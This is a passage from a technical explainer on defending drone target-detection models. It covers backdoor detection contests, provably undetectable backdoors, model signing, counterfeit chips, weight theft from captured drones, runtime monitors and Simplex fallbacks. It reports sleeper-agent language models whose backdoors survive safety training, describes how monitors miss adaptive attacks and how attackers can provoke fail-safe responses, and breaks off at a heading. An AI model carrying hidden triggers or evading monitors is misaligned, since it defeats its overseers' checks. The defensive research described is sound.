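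It can also be hard for people to recognise the triggers that a search reconstructs. In a 2024 contest, teams reconstructed triggers from one image classifier with 16 backdoors, and 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. The entry from TrojAI's researchers had the second-highest recognition rate. For the 12 triggers that the contestants knew in advance, people chose correctly 45% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time, but an elephant-skin texture only 5% of the time.

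### Looking inside the model

Weight analysis needs no pictures. The inspector trains many models, some clean and some backdoored, computes statistics of their weights, and fits a second program to tell the two groups apart. Reese and colleagues found the method fast and most effective on small models, but much less effective on large ones, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. It also works better when the suspect model is an adapted version of a public one, because the inspector can subtract the public model's weights and examine only the changes. This won't expose a backdoor that was already in the public model.

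Other methods examine activations, the signals inside a network as it processes an input. TrojAI's researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the activations of 40 backdoored language models. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Using the best layer for each backdoor, the probes averaged 0.935. But the researchers used known triggers to train the probes. The result shows that an active backdoor leaves a clear trace inside the model, which could help a developer who has captured a trigger, but not that an inspector could find an unknown backdoor. An attempt to isolate a backdoor's internal signal with a sparse autoencoder, a less supervised method, was inconclusive.

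### Pruning and retraining

Some defences try to repair the model instead of checking it for a backdoor. The neurons that serve a backdoor often stay idle on clean pictures, so Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are idle on such pictures. Other defences retrain the model on trusted data, or train a new model to copy only its behaviour on clean inputs.

TrojAI measured such repairs by a score called fidelity, where $A$ is the attack's success rate and $C$ is accuracy on clean inputs:

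$$\text{Fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts the attack's success from 98% to 20% and clean accuracy from 90% to 87%, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.97, or about 0.77. With that score, the trigger still works one time in five. In a late-2024 snapshot of the language-model leaderboard, the best entry scored 0.52, not far ahead of the 0.45 scored by an entry that carried the name of the organisers' example code.

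Repairing a clean model also reduces its accuracy somewhat. Retraining can fail to remove a backdoor at all. In the "sleeper agents" experiments that Reese and colleagues review, language models kept their backdoors through standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers more precisely.

### What TrojAI found

TrojAI started in 2020 and ran a series of competitions. The test team, led by NIST, built 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. The models included 918 object detectors, as well as image classifiers, malware detectors, game-playing agents and language models of up to 9 billion weights. For each round, the team published some labelled models for practice and kept the others secret. Competitors submitted programs, which NIST ran on its own machines without an internet connection, so competitors could not inspect the secret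 models by hand. Later rounds supplied fewer practice models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored.

The results depended heavily on the type of backdoor. In a 2024 round on language models, the top four teams separated clean from backdoored models perfectly, with an AUC of 1. The secret test set had only 12 models. Luck is still an unlikely explanation, because if half were backdoored, a random ranking would be perfect once in 924 tries. But 12 models represent few kinds of attack, and to qualify for that round, a backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. When the researchers tried the same four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, results varied widely and at worst were about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same change lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. A backdoor that works only half the time could still be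 useful to an enemy with many vehicles to hide.

False alarms were a persistent problem. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake these "natural trojans" for planted ones. An enemy can exploit natural shortcuts too, so such an alarm may still be worth investigating. Detection programs also tended to fit the quirks of one competition and needed a lot of work to handle another type of model.

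Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can reduce the threat but can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. They call large language models a "security crisis" because they accept too many possible inputs for existing methods to search. The perfect scores are consistent with this, since the backdoors in that round used fixed trigger phrases. Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing, provenance checks, filtering during operation, monitoring and testing by an AI red team.

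A drone's vehicle detector is easier to check for backdoors than a chatbot. It is small, it has few possible labels, and a developer with enough computing power can train hundreds of clean and backdoored versions for comparison. A military that buys only the finished model file, without knowing how the supplier trained it, will struggle to build comparison versions that match it as closely.

### Backdoors that no test can detect

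*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that some backdoors can't be detected, even with better tools, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In one construction, a malicious trainer adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the model's answer if it does. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to set off the backdoor, which would mean breaking the signature scheme. Someone who can read the weights may still notice the extra component.

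In the other construction, the trainer uses the right data and procedure but tampers with the random numbers that training requires. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the buyer receives the weights and the random numbers. The proof covers a simple type of network with random internal features, not the deep networks in modern detectors.

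A signature would be an awkward trigger for a drone, because the model must receive it exactly and camera noise would probably corrupt one painted on a vehicle. The theorem matters more for what it shows about the limits of inspection. Neither a clean test result nor a valid signature on the model file proves that an untrusted contractor trained the model honestly. A buyer that trains the model itself, using its own source of random numbers, blocks the second construction but is still exposed to poisoned data.

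Poisoning the training data gives an attacker less power to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels of training examples. For the backdoor to work, the training procedure must learn the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so these attackers can't install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for that defender to learn.

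Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was easy, the attacker's models applied it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. When the rule was hard, both stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly or designs poisoned inputs around a secret key. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, but there may be none before a weapon's first failure. When Kaneko used an existing reconstruction tool to find examples, it worked well for triggers made of one or two phrases but mostly failed for triggers that required ten at once.

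A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Kaneko cites a 2025 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues on this approach, called oblivious defence. As a toy case, suppose the correct rule is linear, so that $f(x) = f(x+r) - f(r)$ for any $r$, and that the numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. To evaluate a suspicious input $x$, the defender picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtracts the second output from the first. Each of these inputs is completely random on its own, so a trigger in $x$ has no special effect. If the backdoor changes the output on one input in a million, the result is wrong at most twice in a million, and the defender never learns whether there was a backdoor. A vehicle detector doesn't follow a rule this simple, so its developer can't use the trick directly.

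## How can a military tell a genuine model from a counterfeit?

Even if a military trains its vehicle detector itself and finds no backdoor, someone can replace the detector before it reaches the drone. Suppose version 8 of the strike drone's detector goes from the training centre to a model store, then to a maintenance laptop at a forward base, and finally to the drone's onboard computer. An opponent could replace it at any of these points.

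### One signature over every file

A model update contains several files, such as the weights, the detection threshold and the list of target types. If the training centre signed each file separately, an opponent could combine the genuine weights of version 8 with the genuine threshold file of version 5, which might be much lower. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) prevents this with a single signature over the whole set. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. For the drone, it would work like this:

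1. The training centre computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the update.
2. It puts the hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key, which it keeps secret.
3. The drone checks the signature with the matching public key.
4. The drone recomputes the hash of each file it received and rejects the update if any of them differs from the list.

The public key can check signatures but can't make them, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use that key to sign a false update. A captured MAVLink drone, however, contains the same secret key that signs its commands.

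The signature exposes edited weights, a swapped threshold file and a damaged download, so the military doesn't have to trust the model store. But a valid signature from the wrong signer doesn't prove that a model is genuine, because anyone can sign their own model. In OpenSSF's podcast *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac describes models on the public site Hugging Face that carry the name of Meta's Llama but come from other people. The drone therefore has to accept only signatures made with its own military's keys.

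Signing also can't reveal tampering that happened before the model was signed. Maruseac mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a saved copy of the model that training then resumed from. A training centre would sign the result without noticing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the industry group CoSAI, recommends one signed statement at the end of training and another at publication, because an insider could tamper with the model in between.

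A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

Civilian model collections have begun to use OMS. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Kaggle, another public collection, has worked with the OMS project to create and check signatures when models are uploaded.

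### Records of how the model was made

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim, or attestation. An integrity claim ties a model to its hash, a provenance claim describes the data and process used to make it, and a property claim might give its score on a particular test. SLSA's *Software attestations* recommends a standard structure in which a signed envelope contains a statement identifying and describing the file. If the statement identifies the file by its hash, nobody can pass off one model's test results as another's.

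*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six things to record about training: the data, the code, the software environment, the settings, the computing hardware, and the run itself, with its times, logs and output. A security check would then use these records to decide whether to admit, quarantine or block each model. The position paper includes a plan for experiments but no results yet.

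A contractor that writes its own records could falsify them. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that writes the records instead. The developer submits data, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model in a closed environment. It then hashes all the inputs and outputs and signs a list of components, known as an AI bill of materials. The list took about 0.4 seconds to produce, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. The platform detected unauthorised changes to the recorded files.

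In exchange, developers can't run their own code on it, and the prototype handles only a few standard kinds of training. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that poisoned data in a valid format gets through. The list would still help investigators trace a poisoned dataset to every model that used it.

When a military compresses a model to fit the onboard computer, for instance by rounding the weights, the new file has a different hash, so the original signature no longer applies. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, proposes signing both versions. The draft cites 2025 research in which attackers succeeded 88.7% of the time in planting malicious changes in compressed models that passed standard security checks. The military should therefore test the compressed version of the detector, since that is the version it will use in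 flight.

OMS can currently hold only one statement per file, so a model with a long history may need tens of signature files. Version 2 is meant to combine them. The developers first considered putting one signed statement on each line, but Maruseac points out that someone could delete a line. This could remove, for example, a report that the detector failed its winter test.

### Checking a contractor's training run

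A buyer might want proof that a contractor trained a model only on the agreed data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to check this with much less computation than repeating the whole training run. At each training step, software records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random sample of about 1% of the steps and checks that the results match.

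If the system repeats each step with probability $p$, and $k$ of the steps used undeclared data, the chance of repeating at least one of those is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 1%, the chance is 1% for a single false step, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system almost always detected undeclared data in the amounts that earlier studies had found sufficient for poisoning. Training took at most 19% longer in the main experiment and needed at most 11% more memory.

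Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. By the formula, if an attacker concentrated it in five steps, there would be only about a 5% chance that any of them would be checked, although five steps may be too few to plant a backdoor. The method also proves only which data the contractor used, not that the data is clean.

A more serious problem for a weapons buyer is that the recording software runs on the contractor's machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the contractor can't forge or alter the software's trusted core, which they protect by making the code hard to read. That may deter a careless or mildly dishonest company, but an intelligence service could spend months deciphering the code.

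Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that assumption by letting the contractor prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure, without revealing the data. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), researchers are only beginning to formalise and prototype such proofs for training. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights, and consider it too slow. It is too slow for a language model, but a small vehicle detector can have about 10 million weights. At one second per step, 100,000 steps would take about 28 hours, which a weapons programme could probably accept if the method works for detectors.

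### From the laptop to the running detector

The maintenance laptop at the forward base is probably the least protected computer on the route. If only the laptop checks the update's signature, an attacker who controls it can install anything. If the drone checks the signature, the attacker can block the update but can't alter it unnoticed. CoSAI recommends checking immediately before the software loads the model into memory, because someone could change the files after an earlier check.

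The program that checks the model could also be a counterfeit, so designers use secure boot to guard against this. A small program that the manufacturer permanently fixed in the chip starts first and checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program then checks the operating system, and so on up to the detector. If any check fails, the drone doesn't start. Secure boot often covers only programs, so designers have to extend it to the weights, the threshold, the target list and the map.

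Secure boot doesn't tell the crew which version has started, so before launch they can ask the drone by a procedure called device attestation:

1. The ground station sends the drone a fresh random number.
2. A security chip in the drone signs that number together with the hashes of everything the drone loaded at startup. The chip's private key never leaves it.
3. The ground station checks the signature and compares the hashes with the approved list.

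Including a new random number in each question prevents a drone from replaying an old answer. A tampered drone might still forward the question to a genuine drone and return its reply, so the crew should send the question over a cable while the drone is unable to communicate with other drones.

Both checks cover only the drone's state at startup, so neither will detect an intruder changing the weights in memory ten minutes later. The drone can recompute the hash of its weights during flight, but a powerful enough intruder could also interfere with the program that does this. None of these checks detects false inputs to the camera.

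### The joint guidance of March 2026

In March 2026, the NSA and agencies from seven other countries published joint guidance on AI supply chains. The New Zealand edition, NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), lists six components a buyer has to examine: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

For models, the guidance recommends the following, among other measures:

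- File formats that hold only weights, so that opening a model can't run hidden code.
- Hashes or signatures, and a registry of the versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved.
- Tests at the start and at regular intervals, with reference data that an attacker can't reach.
- Monitoring of inputs and outputs for odd behaviour.
- Pruning, compression or further training, which can break up malware hidden in the weights.

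The last measure changes the file, so a military that applies it has to test and sign the model again.

The advice on hardware is much shorter. NCSC-NZ treats AI hardware like any other computer equipment and recommends signed drivers and firmware, verified boot (also called secure boot), logging and separate networks for administration. This guidance is sensible for an office or a data centre, but it does not cover counterfeit chips, rollback to old versions or revocation. All three matter more for a weapon that may sit in a crate for a year and then fly without a communications link.

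### Counterfeit chips

A counterfeit chip may be an old one with a new label, a cheaper model sold as a better one, an unauthorised copy, or a chip that someone has deliberately altered. Even a counterfeit made without malicious intent can impair the detector. A slower processor delays detections. A substitute camera module may sharpen or colour the picture differently, so the detector receives images unlike those in its training data.

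If the manufacturer gave each genuine processor its own private key, the crew can have the chip sign a random number, and an unauthorised copy without such a key will fail the test. A worn-out genuine chip sold as new will still pass because its key is real. Many simpler parts, such as lenses and voltage regulators, have no key, so the military has to rely on trusted suppliers and physical inspection for them.

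X-ray inspection and electrical testing take time, so buyers usually examine a sample. Suppose 20 of 1,000 camera modules are counterfeit. A buyer who tests 50 at random has about a 64% chance of finding at least one counterfeit. For a 95% chance, the buyer has to test about 140.

Developers can also film a standard test scene with every finished drone and compare the detector's scores with reference values. This checks the camera, processor and model together and would probably expose a poor substitute, but not a chip that behaves normally until it receives a particular signal.

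### Stolen keys and old versions

Someone who steals the training centre's private key can sign any model, and every drone will accept it. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping such keys in special hardware that signs without releasing them, and changing them regularly. A military can also require two signatures from separate offices, so that one stolen key isn't enough to get a counterfeit accepted.

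CoSAI describes a newer approach, in which the signer receives a short-lived certificate. OpenSSF recommends the Sigstore service for this because signers then have no long-term key to lose. A thief would have to take over the signer's account instead. Classified networks can't depend on a public internet service, but OMS also works with a private copy of Sigstore.

According to investigators of the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result itself. CoSAI instead gives the attack as an example of a leaked signing key, but a short-lived certificate wouldn't have helped. Protecting the key is not enough without also protecting the systems that produce the file.

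An opponent may not need a stolen key if an old version of the model has a known weakness. For example, version 5 may fail to detect tanks under a certain net, but it still passes the signature check because the training centre once signed it. To prevent such a rollback, the training centre puts a version number in one of the signed files. The drone stores the highest number it has accepted in a hardware counter that can only go up, and refuses anything lower. This also makes mistakes harder to undo. If version 8 is faulty, the unit can't return to version 7 until the training centre signs the old weights again as version 9.

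The counter doesn't protect a drone that never received version 8. An opponent who can block updates can keep the drone on version 7, which the counter will still accept as current.

### Withdrawing a model without a link

If the training centre learns that version 8 is dangerous or that someone has stolen its key, it can revoke its approval, but a drone without a link won't get the message. Revoking a captured ground station's certificate has the same problem, and the usual remedy in both cases is to make each approval valid only for a limited period.

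The length of that period is as much a military decision as a technical one. If approvals last seven days, a withdrawn model remains usable for up to a week. But a unit that the enemy cuts off for eight days can't use any of its drones, even the sound ones, and an enemy might jam the unit's communications to cause this. The drone also needs a clock that an enemy can't set back, so it can't rely on satellite time alone.

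A small strike drone flies for perhaps an hour, so a check at launch covers nearly the whole period when it could do harm. The crew's laptop can hold the latest list of withdrawn models and keys, even if the list has to be delivered by courier. Weapons that wait in place for months, such as sea mines, are harder to check. Their designers have to choose between an approval that lasts for months and a weapon that may switch itself off before the enemy arrives.

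### When the enemy has the drone

A captured drone can give the enemy white-box access to its detector, so designers try to keep the weights out of reach.

A drone has to decrypt its model's weights to use them, so encrypting the stored file gives little protection if the decrypted weights then sit in ordinary memory. *Tessera* (Naskar, 2026) tested this on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and vehicles whose main processor and AI processor share memory. Using administrator rights, but without exploiting a security flaw, Naskar recovered every weight of three models.

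In Naskar's proposed design, the weights stay encrypted in shared memory, and a circuit decrypts small pieces only as they enter the AI processor. Each device has its own private key fixed in the chip, and the developer encrypts the model's key for that one device, so a copied file won't work on another device. Naskar projects a loss of only 1.6% of memory speed, based on calculations and measurements on existing hardware, but nobody has built the chip yet. The design also doesn't address attackers who open the chip, disturb its operation or measure its power use, as a state laboratory with a captured drone would probably do.

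Measuring power use may be less effective than earlier studies suggested. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who tries to work out a model's weights from the processor's power use. Without measurement noise, the attacker needed fewer than ten recordings to find a standard encryption key, but more than 150,000 to find the exact weights of even simple networks.

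However, an opponent can design adversarial patterns without the exact weights. Qaiss and colleagues found that a working approximation took 5,000 recordings for a network with eight layers and 20,000 for one with 11, while 200,000 were not enough for one with 21. With realistic noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million. A captured drone could produce ten million recordings in 28 hours at 10 milliseconds per run, so time alone won't protect a shallow network. Deeper layers are the main obstacle because the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with depth.

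Anti-tamper hardware is designed to erase a drone's decryption key before anyone can extract it, usually when sensors detect that someone has opened the case. Erasing a 256-bit key is much faster than erasing a whole model, and the encrypted weights are unreadable without it. But a crashed drone with a dead battery can't erase anything, so designers can have the key loaded at launch and kept only in memory that loses its contents without power. A brief power failure in flight would then also erase the key and disable the detector.

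An opponent who gets the drone running again can still place vehicles in front of it and watch what it does, which gives them black-box access to the detector. Designers can make this harder by having the detector run only with a valid mission order that expires soon after launch.

The risk of model theft also grows with the number of drones a military loses. If an opponent has a 1% chance of extracting the model from each lost drone, independently of the others, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% after 100 losses and 95% after 300. An army that loses small drones every day should assume that the enemy will eventually have the weights. Encryption and anti-tamper hardware delay this, but the detector must also be robust against an enemy who has the weights.

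Replacing the model makes a stolen copy less useful only if the new model is different enough. The transferability experiments suggest that patterns made for one detector may work well on another with the same design, data and pretrained base. Retraining version 8 on slightly more footage may therefore achieve little. A more different replacement takes longer to develop and test, so a military might prepare it before the first model is lost.

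### Fingerprints and watermarks

A military can try to identify a model by its behaviour when it can't check the file's hash, for instance because the supplier delivers the model sealed inside a chip or because the suspect copy is in an enemy drone.

A developer can fingerprint an approved detector without changing it by choosing pictures on which it gives unusual answers, such as borderline cases that another detector would probably judge differently. If a suspect model gives the same answers on 95 of 100 such pictures, it is probably the approved model or a close variant.

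A developer can add a watermark during training, for example by teaching the model to label 30 secret pictures in an arbitrary way, with ten possible labels. An unrelated model would match each label about one time in ten. If the matches are independent, its chance of matching at least 15 is about 1 in 28 million, so a model that does so is almost certainly a copy.

A thief can weaken a watermark by retraining or pruning the model, or remove it altogether by training a new model on the old one's outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) cites several watermarks designed to survive this kind of copying. Watermarks also pose a risk in a weapon, because they are technically backdoors planted by the owner. If the secret pictures share a marking and the enemy learns it, the enemy may be able to use it to make the detector err.

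The main weakness of both methods as proof of identity is that they tolerate changes. If someone adds a backdoor to the approved detector, the altered model will probably still match the fingerprint and carry the watermark, because almost everything else is the same, but its hash will differ. Fingerprints and watermarks are therefore better suited to showing that an enemy's model derives from a stolen one than to deciding whether a drone may load an update.

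## What should a weapon do when it cannot trust its inputs?

A drone running the approved model can still receive false inputs, and neither a hardened detector nor authenticated signals will stop all of them. Designers therefore add monitors, programs that run beside the detector and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. They must also decide what the drone does after an alarm, and a bad choice can do more harm than the attack.

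### What a monitor can look for

Some monitors look for signs of manipulation in a single image. *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu, 2026) lists several methods. One runs the model on both the image and a simplified copy, such as one with fewer colours, and raises an alarm if the answers differ. The model should still recognise a tank in the simplified copy, but a finely tuned adversarial pattern may stop working. Another method compares the network's internal signals with those that clean images produce. Like the broken defences described earlier, many of these detectors fail against attackers who adapt to them.

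Other monitors measure how much an image differs from the training data. They can flag fog or strange terrain as well as an attack, which is useful because the drone may need to be equally careful with either. But they can miss an attack if the altered image still resembles the training data.

A monitor can also check for disagreement over time. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle driving at 15 metres a second moves half a metre between frames, so a classification that changes from tank to bus and back within a second is suspicious. This check works well against brief interference, but it can't detect a painted pattern that causes the same error in every frame.

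*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks and a monitor in CARLA, a driving simulator. The attacks targeted the cameras of two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, on a 1.1-kilometre route. One blurred the images, as sound waves can do by disturbing a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured strips, as electromagnetic interference can, and the third made small digital changes that caused objects to appear where there were none. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Constant blur cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13, and attacking about two of the 20 frames each second was enough to cause dangerous driving. The results for individual settings are noisy, though. Interfuser scored 74 without an attack and 100 under some of the interference.

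The monitor, also called AD², compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other and with the previous frame. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, 1,780 of them clean, and took only 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card. The test route was new, but the monitor had been trained on the same three attacks, so the perfect score is little evidence that it would detect a fourth. A general test for unfamiliar images did much worse, partly separating blurred images from clean ones but failing to separate those altered by the other two attacks.

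Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attackers don't know about the monitor. They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which is plausible for interference with a camera. The argument doesn't hold for a painted vehicle, which looks equally odd from every camera and in every frame. The strike drone in the running example has only one optical camera, so it could compare frames over time but not overlapping views.

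### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor flags 99% of attacked frames and 1% of clean ones, and one frame in 1,000 carries an attack. Out of 100,000 frames, 100 carry an attack, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean frames. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. In general, with detection rate $d$, false-alarm rate $f$ and a share $q$ of attacked frames,

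$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,q}{d\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

The share $q$ matters as much as the monitor's quality. In a sector where one frame in ten carries an attack, 92% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

If the drone broke off its attack at every alarm, it would often abandon attacks needlessly. During a ten-second approach at ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% gives a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming independent frames. Even if a detector raised no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, its true rate could still be as high as 0.17% at 95% confidence. At CARLA's 20 frames a second, that would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds on average.

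Designers can require several alarms in a row. If errors were independent from frame to frame, three consecutive false alarms would occur once in a million tries, and the monitor would still catch 97% of attacks that last three frames. But successive frames tend to share errors, so the real benefit is smaller.

An alarm with a 9% chance of being real can still be worth acting on. Suppose that ignoring a real alarm always leads to a strike on the wrong object, and that a commander considers such a strike 50 times as bad as a missed target. The drone should then hold fire whenever the chance that an alarm is real exceeds one in 51, or about 2%. A 9% chance may not justify sending the drone home, and almost certainly doesn't justify destroying it.

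### A simple controller that can take over

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that completely verifying realistic systems with learned parts is still infeasible. It recommends complementing verification with the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified complex controller runs the machine and a simpler one is ready to take over.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built such a system on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program, divides the chip into two isolated parts. The learned controller runs under Linux in one part, which the design treats as untrusted. The other part contains everything critical to safety, including a safe controller that can do only simple things such as stopping, and a monitor that decides which controller is in charge. An intruder who takes over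 the Linux part can't reach the monitor unless the hypervisor itself has a flaw. A single chip also suits a small drone that has no room for two computers.

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on a small rover and a pendulum that has to be kept upright, and the backup prevented failures of the learned controller. For the pendulum, the monitor checked whether the safe controller could still recover the balance. For the rover, it enforced a safety envelope, which can limit speed, position and distance from obstacles. The monitor didn't look for attacks, and a monitor of this kind can work without identifying why the machine is about to do something dangerous.

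The difficulty lies in choosing when to switch. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a method that predicts every position a vehicle could reach and switches if any of them touches an obstacle. Take a drone that flies at 30 metres a second straight towards the edge of its permitted area and can accelerate sideways at 9 metres per second squared. Its turning radius is

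$$r = \frac{v^2}{a} = \frac{30^2}{9} = 100 \text{ metres}$$

If the switch takes half a second, the drone flies another 15 metres first, so the monitor has to act at least 115 metres before the edge. It also needs a margin for position error. If the position is false, the monitor will switch in the wrong place, so it depends on the navigation checks described earlier.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) points out that the original Simplex design requires a provably safe backup, which can be difficult to build. It proposes a version that guarantees safety even if the backup contains errors.

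For a weapon, the obvious backup is a small program that keeps the warhead safe. Engineers can verify that this program never permits an engagement outside the assigned area, after the mission order expires, or without a valid target type. They can't verify that the object in the picture is a tank, because nobody has a formula for what a tank looks like. Simplex can therefore limit where and when a drone attacks, but whether it attacks the right object still depends on the learned model.

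### When detection makes things worse

In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms* (October 2026), Homaei, Emami and colleagues measured separately how well a defence detects an attack and how much damage the attack still does. They simulated a civil task in which a language model sends three drones to collect data from 20 ground sensors. The model chooses which sensors to visit based on reports of their backlogs, batteries and radio links. The attacker falsifies these reports so that the drones visit the wrong sensors, and the damage is the number of data packets lost.

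| Attacker | Defence | Cost (1 = no attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Alters reports in transit | None | 3.13 |
| Alters reports in transit | First layer | 5.61 |
| Alters reports in transit | First layer and fallback | 2.24 |
| Controls the node that signs the reports | First layer | 3.16 |
| Controls the node that signs the reports | First and second layers | 5.51 |
| Controls the node that signs the reports | First and second layers and fallback | 2.24 |

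The first layer checks that each report has a valid cryptographic tag and physically possible values. It rejected every report that an attacker had altered in transit. It was no better than no defence against a compromised node that signed its own false reports, because the tags were genuine and the node could triple a sensor's reported backlog without leaving the possible range.

The second layer compares the reports with what the drones' routes and earlier visits predict. It can check the reported quality of a radio link, for example, because that depends largely on the distance between drone and sensor. This layer rejected every false report from the compromised node, and the attacker's intended schedule took effect in only 0.2% of the time steps, down from 7%. Yet the cost rose from 3.16 to 5.51. Whenever the software rejected a report, it used the last accepted one instead, and because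 the attack never stopped, that report became increasingly outdated. A weapon that did the same could reject a suspicious picture and attack the place where it last detected a tank, even if the tank has since moved.

The fallback is a simple scheduler that ignores the current reports. It favours sensors that the drones haven't visited for a long time and that had a large backlog in the last accepted report. It lowered the cost to 2.24, but it ran about 93% of the time, so the attacker had practically disabled the language model. A rule that only prevents any sensor from going unvisited for too long did almost as well by itself, lowering the cost of the attack in transit to 2.33. Like a Simplex monitor, this rule limits an attack's effects without trying to detect the attack.

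Attackers who kept their changes small enough to stay below the alarm thresholds raised the cost by only 2% to 8% against the full set of defences. These results come from 30 simulated runs on one small site. Homaei and colleagues tested only one way of replacing rejected reports and caution that others may do better. They also never ran the simple fallback scheduler for a whole mission without an attack, so it is unclear how much the language model normally improves on it.

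### A safe default as a target

If a drone responds to every alarm in the same way, an opponent can trigger that response just by making something look wrong. This is probably easier than making the detector report a bus where there is a tank. Similarly, the APRICOT patches caused a false detection of some kind far more often than they caused the intended one.

| Response to an alarm | Cost | What an opponent gains by provoking it |
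|---|---|---|
| Hold fire and keep searching | A missed target | Protection for any vehicle that sets off alarms |
| Return to base | The mission | One drone fewer until it can fly again |
| Loiter | Time and battery charge | A drone that stays within reach |
| Ask a human | Time, and a working radio link | Overloaded operators |
| Disarm or self-destruct | The use of the weapon, or the weapon itself | A drone lost without a shot |

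*Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) warned that attackers could exploit a drone's fail-safe responses. If a drone hovers when it loses its link, jamming can hold it in place, where it is easier to shoot down or capture. If it destroys itself when its sensors indicate capture, false readings could trigger that response.

Research on driverless cars describes the same problem. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) calls it "semantic denial of service", an attack that provokes an overly cautious decision, such as a permanent stop. *A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (2019) considers attackers who overwhelm the sensors of delivery vehicles to force emergency stops, perhaps across a whole fleet. Too much caution can also stop a vehicle from finishing its route when there is no attacker. Interfuser, which has a built-in safety controller, generally lost less performance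 under attack than Transfuser, but in the unattacked run it drove so slowly that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

Having no default response to a lost input can be dangerous. *Exploring Jamming and Hijacking Attacks for Micro Aerial Drones* (2024) reports that a small drone flying autonomously crashed when it lost its link, because it had no safe mode. Stopping isn't always safe either. The Japan Times (2025) reports that a drone boat stalled during a U.S. Navy test off California and another drone boat ran into it. The cause was a software fault, not an attack.

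How long the response lasts also matters. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design the backup controller stays in charge permanently, so an attacker who triggered it once would keep it in control for the rest of the mission. Their version can switch back, but if it does so too readily, the machine may alternate between the two controllers, which Nesti and colleagues warn can make it unstable. Homaei and colleagues' swarm leaves the fallback only after three clean time steps in a row.

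Designers can reduce what an enemy gains by deliberately setting off alarms if they have the drone try the least disruptive response first. After one alarm, the drone might look again from another angle or check the thermal camera. If the doubt remains, it can hold fire on that vehicle but keep searching for others. Responses that would sacrifice the drone should require evidence from several independent sensors. An enemy may still protect some tanks by making them look suspicious, but this is usually acceptable for a weapon.

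### What a human supervisor can catch

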